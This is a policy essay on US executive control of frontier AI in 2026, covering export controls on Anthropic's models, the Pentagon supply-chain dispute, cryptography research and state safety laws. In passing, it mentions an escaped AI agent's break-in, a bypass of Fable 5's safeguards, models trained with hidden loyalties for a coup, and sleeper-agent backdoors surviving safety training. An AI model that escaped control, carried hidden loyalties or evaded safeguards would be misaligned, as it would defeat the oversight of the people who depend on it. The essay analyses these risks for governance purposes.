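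Even the incident channel depends on people outside the White House. A president can warn Beijing about an escaped AI agent only if the company that built it notices and tells the government. A hotline would have been useless during the two months OpenAI took to understand its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Fixing that requires monitoring inside the companies and a duty to report what they find, neither of which a president can get by negotiating with Xi.

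## How executive control worked in 2026

Supporters of executive control predict that a president's officials will act quickly, know more than outsiders and follow a single policy. Those predictions can be compared with what the Trump administration has done since June 2026. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models, got OpenAI to limit the release of another, and reportedly asked both companies to pause a line of research.

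### A review that companies could decline

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company shared it only with selected companies and agencies, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Officials who had been content to leave release decisions to developers now wanted to see such models before release. In early May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change of approach. The department already had similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

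Trump signed Order 14409 on 2 June. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials had 60 days to set up a review that would work as follows:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government networks, helps to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Its director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
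2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

An earlier draft reportedly asked for 90 days, and lobbying brought it down, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). But the 30 days run only until the trusted partners get the model, so the public could wait longer. The review covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify for review. The Congressional Research Service adds that major developers could decline to take part, and that the review might be too short to find the dangers.

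Trump's order included a clause disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause only stops officials from treating that section of the order as a licensing power. Another clause leaves intact every power that agencies already have under statute, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Eighteen days in June

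By then Anthropic had two new models. Mythos 5 was better at cybersecurity work, and Fable 5 was a version for the general public with safeguards against being used for it.

- **Friday 12 June:** At 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic receives a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It now needs a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and faces criminal and civil penalties if it disobeys. Lutnick doesn't explain why the restrictions are necessary, according to a Bloomberg story republished as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic can't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cuts everyone off that night.
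- **Monday 15 June:** Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department.
- **Tuesday 23 June:** A customer sues the government. Stanciuc (2026), in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, identifies it as an American legal-technology firm with Canadian developers.
- **Friday 26 June:** Lutnick lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff. He keeps Fable 5 restricted and reserves the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports.
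- **Tuesday 30 June:** Lutnick lifts the controls on both models. Anthropic has agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.
- **Wednesday 1 July:** Customers get Fable 5 back.

The government and Anthropic agree that someone had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, but they disagree about how serious the problem was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the administration's account, as given by David Sacks. Sacks said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the technique could make Fable usable as a cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and resorted to export controls only when the company refused.

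Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that exposed a few minor, previously known software flaws. The company says that other public models could find the same flaws without such a technique, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

The decision to lift the order doesn't show whether the flaw was serious. Officials would have lifted it if Anthropic had fixed a serious flaw, but also if they had overrated a minor one and wanted to back down without embarrassment. After the partial release, Axios reported that it was still unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

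The executive acted as fast as its supporters say it can, and the models were offline within hours of Lutnick's letter. No legislature and few courts could have managed that. But the order was imprecise. It restricted foreigners, and because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from anyone else, Americans lost the models too, as did people who were using Mythos to protect computer networks. Anthropic had offered the European Union access in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order took it away days later. Supporters of executive control can answer that officials had no more precise measure available at short notice, and that few regulators could investigate a product, negotiate repairs and return it to the market in 18 days.

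### GPT-5.6 and de facto licensing

On the day Lutnick partly relented, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, but only for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for this. Sam Altman called it "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared the model for general release around 8 July, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress quotes.

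OpenAI held back a finished product for nearly two weeks, although it had received no order and the voluntary framework did not yet exist, since the agencies had until 1 August to write it. The Center for American Progress calls this de facto licensing, meaning that developers wait for official approval even though no law requires a permit. Lutnick's wording supports this description. When he lifted the controls on Anthropic, he wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

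Chatham House calls the administration's approach "volatile", and the dates support this. Trump disclaimed licensing on 2 June, his commerce secretary imposed a licence requirement on 12 June, and the requirement was gone by the end of the month. A defender would say that officials acted as a sensible regulator does, restricting a model when they learned of a danger and releasing it when the company dealt with the danger.

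Some critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. The limits on GPT-5.6 are evidence against that suspicion, since OpenAI had much better relations with the government. OpenAI got a request while Anthropic got an order, but according to Sacks, Anthropic had first turned down a request.

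But it's hard to see how the administration's supporters can argue both that it was even-handed and that companies were free to say no. If officials treated the two companies alike, then a company that refuses a request can expect an order, and the requests aren't really voluntary.

### Whether using a model is an export

Companies normally check a public list of controlled items to find out whether they need an export licence. Biden's diffusion framework had added the weights of some advanced models to the list, but the Trump administration had already dropped the framework. Lutnick therefore needed another way to require a licence, which depended on several legal steps.

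The first was an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that comes before an ordinary regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

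The reason for requiring a licence also has to match the restriction. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that they match poorly. Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but he restricted foreigners of every nationality, including Canadians. He also cited a section of the 2018 export statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology, which gives him a somewhat stronger legal basis.

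To reach foreigners inside the United States, Lutnick relied on the idea of a deemed export. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as an export to China. (Permanent residents don't count as foreign for this purpose.)

But a deemed export requires someone to release the technology, and Anthropic's customers probably never received any. Fable's users type questions and get answers, while the weights and the code stay on Anthropic's servers. In a 2016 rule, the Commerce Department wrote that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Rozenshtein points out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which it would hardly have needed to do if the controls already applied.

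The government could reply that access gives away the technology because rivals can distil the model. The Harvard essay compares this to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the deemed-export rule doesn't cover even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. The government could also make an argument Rozenshtein raises, that an answer explaining how to carry out a cyberattack might itself be controlled technology. That seems plausible for some answers, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and didn't mention particular answers.

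The order's legal basis was therefore fairly strong as applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights, but weak as applied to customers. A defender can reasonably argue that Congress wrote the statute broadly so that officials could respond to unforeseen technologies, and that using a power in a new way isn't unlawful just because it is new.

A judge may never decide the question. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier and had strong reasons to negotiate instead of suing. Legion did sue, but the controls ended a week later, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to decide. Legion could reply that Lutnick had claimed the right to tighten the controls again if circumstances changed. If the court dismisses the case as moot, the law will stay unclear at least until the department sends another letter.

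### The encryption precedent

The government has used export law against software before. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption programs as munitions. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish his encryption program, Snuffle. Officials told him he needed an arms exporter's licence.

Bernstein sued in 1995, and the following year a federal judge ruled that source code is speech. The Clinton administration moved encryption from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's, and the judge struck down the new rules as well. In May 1999 an appeals panel agreed with her, two to one, in *Bernstein v. United States*. The panel objected mainly that officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no effective court supervision. The court later withdrew this ruling, before the government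 relaxed its rules in January 2000.

All three objections apply to Lutnick's letter. He set no standard for Anthropic to meet, the restriction ran "until further notice", and the 2018 statute limits what a court can review. But the panel stressed that its ruling was narrow. The ruling protected source code because programmers write it partly to explain ideas to one another, and nobody reads a model's weights that way. A First Amendment challenge might do better if it focused on Fable's answers, which, unlike the weights, are in words. Legion has made the related argument that the export order restricts informational materials.

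The encryption controls failed for practical reasons as much as legal ones. Anyone with a copy of a program could make another, and foreign programmers wrote their own, so American companies lost sales for no obvious benefit. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) contrasts software that people can download with models that they use remotely. Remote access gives the government more control. Fable was switched off worldwide in an evening after one letter, whereas nobody could recall Snuffle once it was on the internet. This advantage lasts only until a rival offers an equally good model, and it doesn't extend to open models, whose weights anyone can copy.

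### Who examines the models

Anthropic says that in the weeks before Fable's launch it worked with American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. The administration still learned of the problem from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Either the official testers had missed the technique or they had seen something like it and weren't alarmed. Both possibilities weaken the claim that the executive knows best. A defender of executive control could reply that intelligence about how an adversary might use the flaw changed the assessment, but outsiders can't check this.

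The main civilian testers work at CAISSI, in the Commerce Department. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts the center's annual budget at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has been standing in since.

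In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while they implemented Trump's order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican senator Ted Budd objected in *CAISI Letter* (2026), which praises the NSA's expertise but asks the White House to let the centre publish as much as it can, since its findings help American researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. The centre still released its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain that July.

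By autumn the White House was taking closer control. In October it planned to bring in three senior CAISSI officials, who would report to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross (The Information, cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

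Neither the critics nor the former officials gave an example of an altered finding. CAISI was never very independent, since it belongs to a department whose secretary serves at the president's pleasure and signed the order against Anthropic. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that no statute defines its duties, so an administration can move or shrink them at will. The more immediate problem is that outsiders would find it very hard to notice interference without published reports.

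The executive's other experts are unevenly spread. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares responsibility for the classified benchmark, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. The NSA is much stronger. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls it the only federal agency able to test the top models for dangerous abilities. The claim that the executive has superior expertise is therefore convincing for hacking and cryptography, the NSA's specialties, but much less so for medical advice or discrimination.

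### One executive, many officials

The administration did not act with the unity Hamilton expected of a single executive. In June 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the warning about Fable to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing, as Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) points out. Lutnick then signed the letter, although under Trump's order the NSA decides which models are dangerous enough to need a review. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, yet Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, use Mythos in operations against foreign adversaries.

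Trump later tried to put someone in charge by announcing, in early October, a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Bessent and Vice President JD Vance are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Defenders of executive control can cite this as evidence that an executive corrects its mistakes faster than Congress would. Trump named a coordinator four months after his order, which is quick for a government. The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that the White House sees AI mainly as a security matter, and VandeHei thinks the NSA's little-known role in reviewing models helps explain the choice.

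### The request to pause cryptography research

The dispute over cryptography began in private. VandeHei reports that over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics that protects encrypted data. Officials feared that China could steal the work and asked the companies to pause it. The NSA wanted any further research to go to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

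The public heard on 2 December, when the government urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind that relies on different mathematics. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly, restricted access to the findings and consulted officials about what to disclose. They announced no pause and defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026).

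The officials in this dispute saw the rivalry with China as a reason to slow down. Their worry makes sense if the companies' security is poor, since a thief would get in months what might otherwise take years to develop. The companies' answer makes sense if Chinese researchers are close to the same discoveries. Both could be partly right, and the companies' decision to restrict the findings but continue the work is a reasonable compromise.

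Of the year's episodes, this one best supports the case for executive control. The subject needed specialists with security clearances, and a public hearing on half-finished attacks would have helped criminals. VandeHei, who elsewhere complains about the secrecy, calls the cooperation "smart, proactive thinking". But the government's message was muddled. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two notices from 2 December. In one, three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat". The two are compatible, because a spy can store encrypted files today and read them once an attack works, but officials did not explain this.

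The government also knew about the weaknesses only because the companies chose to report them.

### Rules that outsiders can't read

The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, close to their deadline, but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers, who has seen it or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article on de facto licensing, so the two pieces are not independent assessments, but it is easy to verify that the framework has not been published.

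The uncertainty about foreign governments matters because Britain's testers helped examine Fable before its release. If a framework excluded them, the American government would lose one of its few experienced partners.

Secrecy keeps dangerous details from attackers, and it may make a company more willing to cooperate, since a bad result won't reach its investors. But neither reason applies to the steps in a review, the time limits or how a company can contest a decision. Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg obtained and published within days, contained no technical details that could have helped a hacker.

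The list of known cases may also be incomplete. VandeHei reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares its reviews to a secret regulatory regime. He doesn't name the models or his sources, so his report is weaker evidence than Lutnick's letters or OpenAI's announcement. If it is accurate, officials have stopped releases that the public never heard about, and outsiders can't tell whether they held every company to the same standard.

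## What restrains an executive that controls AI

Officials who can hold back a model without giving reasons could use that power against a company whose chief executive criticises the president, or spare one whose owner supports him. Some critics of executive control also fear that a leader with enough AI could escape the restraints of courts, elections and legislatures altogether.

### How AI could replace the people a leader needs

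Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, has published one of the most detailed versions of this argument. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar reason roughly as follows:

1. A leader who wants to seize power illegally, or keep it after losing an election, needs many people's help. Soldiers have to follow orders, police have to arrest opponents, and officials have to keep the government running.
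2. Those people can refuse, and enough refusals will defeat the attempt.
3. Advanced AI could do much of their work. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers, and other systems could replace the analysts who watch the population and the officials who run departments.
4. The leader would then need only to control the AI.

A leader could get that control by openly ordering AI systems built to obey him personally. Someone could also train a hidden loyalty into systems that seem to serve everyone. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to the models that are best at planning, hacking and weapons design.

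Soldiers who resist orders can help restrain an executive. When South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, he sent troops to the National Assembly, but many were slow to carry out their orders. Lawmakers got inside and voted within hours to end it. Machines built to obey the president might have carried out the orders without delay.

The third step is the decisive one. Today's models can't run an army, and weapons still need people to build, fuel and repair them. Surveillance is closer to being automated, because a language model can already read far more messages than any team of analysts. But AI could make a coup harder if its designers trained it to refuse illegal orders more reliably than a frightened conscript would, so it matters a great deal who decides what a model will refuse.

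Company heads could abuse the same power. They have access to new models before anyone else, and one of them could plant a hidden loyalty in a model the military later adopts. A company has no soldiers or police of its own, so its easiest route to power would be through a government that relied on its models. The military therefore has good reason to care what its suppliers build into the models it uses.

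### Two limits in a contract

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, raised these fears together. The fullest account of the facts is in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's 27 August ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for military users were looser than the public ones and allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two prohibitions cover the work of the analysts and soldiers in Forethought's argument. Amodei warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" in a January 2026 essay. He also gave more practical reasons in the negotiations, saying that Claude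 wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

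How much that clause restrains the Pentagon depends on the law. When the dispute began, no statute banned autonomous weapons, and the main American rule on them was a Pentagon directive, which the defense secretary can rewrite. Agencies can also buy data about Americans from brokers, even when they might need a warrant to demand the same data from a phone company. The Pentagon says elected officials should settle such questions, and Anthropic says it needn't supply the tools until they do.

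The dispute came to a head in just over a week:

- **24 February:** Hegseth tells Amodei that Claude has "exquisite capabilities" and gives him three days to accept the clause. If he refuses, Hegseth will designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or may use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.
- **26 February:** Amodei publicly refuses.
- **27 February:** Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announces the designation and forbids the military's contractors and suppliers to do any business with Anthropic, even if it has nothing to do with defence.
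- **3 March:** Hegseth signs the formal designation, which rests on two statutes.
- **4 March:** Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, emails Amodei that they are "very close" to a deal. Two days earlier he had written the memorandum that justified the designation.

Hegseth's threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use and the other implies that it is too valuable to lose.

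### Two statutes, two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under one of the statutes to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. That court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It was not reviewing Lin's decision, and neither ruling overturns the other.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
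|---|---|---|
| **Statute** | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, enacted after a 2010 Senate report on attacks on military systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from 2018, on technology that agencies use |
| **Who can pose the risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Actions under review** | The designation, Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors | The exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| **Can an open contract limit be a supply-chain risk?** | No, because the statute concerns covert sabotage | Yes, whatever the supplier's motive |
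| **Why officials acted** | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a term they thought essential |
| **Procedure** | Unlawful: no notice or hearing first, and no proof of urgency | Lawful: prompt notice and a fair chance to object |
| **Result** | Anthropic won on nearly everything | Anthropic lost, 2 to 1 |

The statutes explain part of the difference, since an American company fits more easily under "any person" than under "an adversary". But both laws list sabotage and the malicious insertion of unwanted functions, and the 2018 law adds anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, reports that the majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, took "manipulate" to mean skilfully control, with no implication of bad intent.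 Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, took the law to cover "nefarious actors" who use deception.

Henderson's reading better fits a list that begins with sabotage. Under the majority's reading, many ordinary software licences could count as manipulation. But the majority's concern is practical, because a supplier's advance notice of a restriction does not help a commander whose system refuses a task in combat.

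The judges also disagreed about the facts. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on occasions when Claude's restrictions stopped it from doing what government users asked, and on a dispute over Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Lin considered similar episodes and thought they showed much less. The refusals she discussed happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the operation. The Pentagon's best evidence was Michael's sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call in real time to get an exception to a limit. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility, but a military planner could reasonably see it as a veto.

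They disagreed most sharply over motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years while the Pentagon kept giving it work, including a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon acted only when the negotiations broke down. Lin pointed to Michael's memorandum, which said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

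The timing can't show whether the government punished Anthropic for its refusal or its criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both. The refusal probably started the conflict, while the criticism helps explain why the punishment went so far. Lin was judging the whole punishment, including a ban on unrelated business that is very hard to explain as a contract dispute. She also required the government to prove that it would have done the same without the criticism, whereas the majority required Anthropic to prove that the criticism was the cause.

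### How far judges defer on security

Both courts said they owed the government deference on national security, but Lin found that deference couldn't make up for the lack of a reason. Michael's memorandum had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a battle. The government stopped defending that claim after Anthropic showed that it couldn't access a model once the military had installed it. Officials also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model, so their only remaining ground was distrust of the company.

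The appeals court majority in Washington thought distrust of Anthropic could be enough to justify labeling it a supply chain risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority as writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling AI "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But every supplier's models are black boxes, so this can't by itself justify excluding one supplier.

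The government's remaining worry was that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version of Claude, creating what Forethought calls a hidden loyalty. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, but tests can miss such tampering. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained models to misbehave in response to a particular cue, and the behaviour survived standard safety training. The worry is therefore technically sound, but the government had no evidence that Anthropic planned to do this.

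This creates a problem for people who want AI to resist abuses of power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend safeguards that stop models from helping with a coup, but under the majority's reading, the Pentagon may have grounds to exclude a company that builds its own limits into a model. Such safeguards would be much safer in a statute or a government contract, where officials could not treat them as a supplier's interference.

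### What each side can claim from the rulings

Defenders of executive control can claim that an appeals court let the Pentagon exclude a supplier for refusing its terms. Even Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon could lawfully choose another company and end its contracts with Anthropic. But the courts did not approve the wider punishment. On 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, Lin blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on unrelated business. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban.

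Critics can claim that this was a real restraint, since Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026, but not that the law protects a supplier that insists on its own limits. In April, the Washington court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The court compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing military technology during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

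Officials may also get some of the wider ban's effect without ordering it. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. But three cases are a small sample, and full courts seldom agree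 to rehear a case. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling.

Courts can restrain the executive only when someone sues. Anthropic had the money to fight two lawsuits at once, but it chose to negotiate over the June export order. A small supplier might accept the Pentagon's terms immediately.

### Congress and inspectors general

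Congress tried to build a check into the older statute. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they wouldn't work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that discussed no milder measures, and Congress did not ask for more, according to Lin. The department's own regulations also require a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote one instead, while he was negotiating the contract.

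A judge enforced these requirements, but she could do so only because Congress had written them into law. In the other case, a few words in the 2018 law helped the government win. Congress could amend that law to say that an openly stated contract term is not a supply-chain risk. Trump could veto such a bill, but the committees, which Democrats will control from January 2027, can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without his approval.

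Inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside federal agencies, can often see secret records that courts and reporters can't. They can report what they find but can't cancel a decision. Their independence is also fragile. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law by failing to give Congress proper notice, but did not reinstate them. The defense secretary can also stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating certain security matters, though Congress must be told. Inspectors general are most effective as a restraint when Congress is willing to act on what it learns.

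### Refusing to sell and refusing to obey

A company's refusal to sell restrains the government only if no other company will sell. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, but other companies took over the work.

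A supplier has more bargaining power when its product is clearly better. Weeks after the designation, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos. This bargaining power will shrink if rivals catch up, and the government's policy of buying from several suppliers will reduce it further. That policy also protects the public from a company head who wants too much influence, so critics can't simply oppose it.

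Forethought's argument treats refusal by government staff as the most important restraint, but officials showed little sign of refusing to cut off Anthropic. Agencies began doing so on the day of Trump's post, and an internal State Department message told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". This is weak evidence of how officials would respond to graver orders, since they have little reason to resign over a change of software. Soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd would have far more reason to refuse, but their refusal would not stop weapons that could operate without them.

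Staff at AI companies showed more independence. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, a direct competitor. The court's majority ruled against Anthropic, although 15 of the 16 outside briefs that the D.C. Circuit lists supported it, including those from former judges, former military leaders and Catholic theologians.

### What publicity can and can't do

Publicity helped Anthropic mainly because so much of it came from Trump and Hegseth. Hegseth's post accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Lin used those words as evidence of retaliation. She would have had much less evidence if an official had imposed the same exclusion in a dry, confidential letter.

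The Center for American Progress offers a good test case for that quieter kind of abuse, a hypothetical in which only the Republicans get a new model before an election. They could use it to find weaknesses in their opponents' record, test thousands of advertisements and secure their own networks.

Officials could justify this as cyber defence by making the party a "trusted partner" under Trump's June order. Russian hackers broke into the Democratic National Committee in 2016, so helping a party defend its computers is a reasonable aim. Helping only one party would be an abuse, but nobody could detect it without knowing who else had asked.

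This would be illegal even if done in secret, because the Hatch Act bars most federal officials, though not the president, from using their positions to influence an election. But the Democrats couldn't challenge a decision they didn't know about. The developer would know, but it would have reason to stay quiet because it would need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. An inspector general or a congressional committee could discover the arrangement only if someone thought to look.

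Publishing the list of early recipients, perhaps after a short delay, would largely solve this problem. It would also expose a company that favoured one party on its own initiative. Officials might want to withhold the names of a few sensitive recipients, such as intelligence contractors, but they could share those names with congressional leaders of both parties.

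## Whether rules made outside the White House bind companies

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI developers. These laws are the obvious test of critics' claim that multi-stakeholder governance produces meetings and statements but nothing a company has to obey. The White House has meanwhile relied on a signed promise from many of the same companies.

### What three states require

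The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely resemble it.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers |
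| **What they must publish** | A framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report with each new model | A safety framework | A safety framework |
| **Outside audit** | Not required, but the framework must describe the use of outside assessors | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| **In force** | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |

The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois audit as the first that any state has required of these companies.

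California gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident puts lives in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. New York allows 72 hours for critical incidents. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, and New York caps them at $1 million for a first violation. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for Google or OpenAI.

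New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The industry lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Critics who say broad participation lets rich companies weaken the rules can fairly cite this example.

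SB 53's most useful clause is probably the one that makes large developers follow their own published frameworks. A developer that could previously drop a safety promise without telling anyone must now publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. California's attorney general can sue a developer that ignores what it published, though a developer can protect itself by promising little.

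In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, and called the framework's wording ambiguous, according to Fortune. The attorney general's office declined to say whether it was investigating. New York and Illinois have no enforcement record because their laws have not taken effect.

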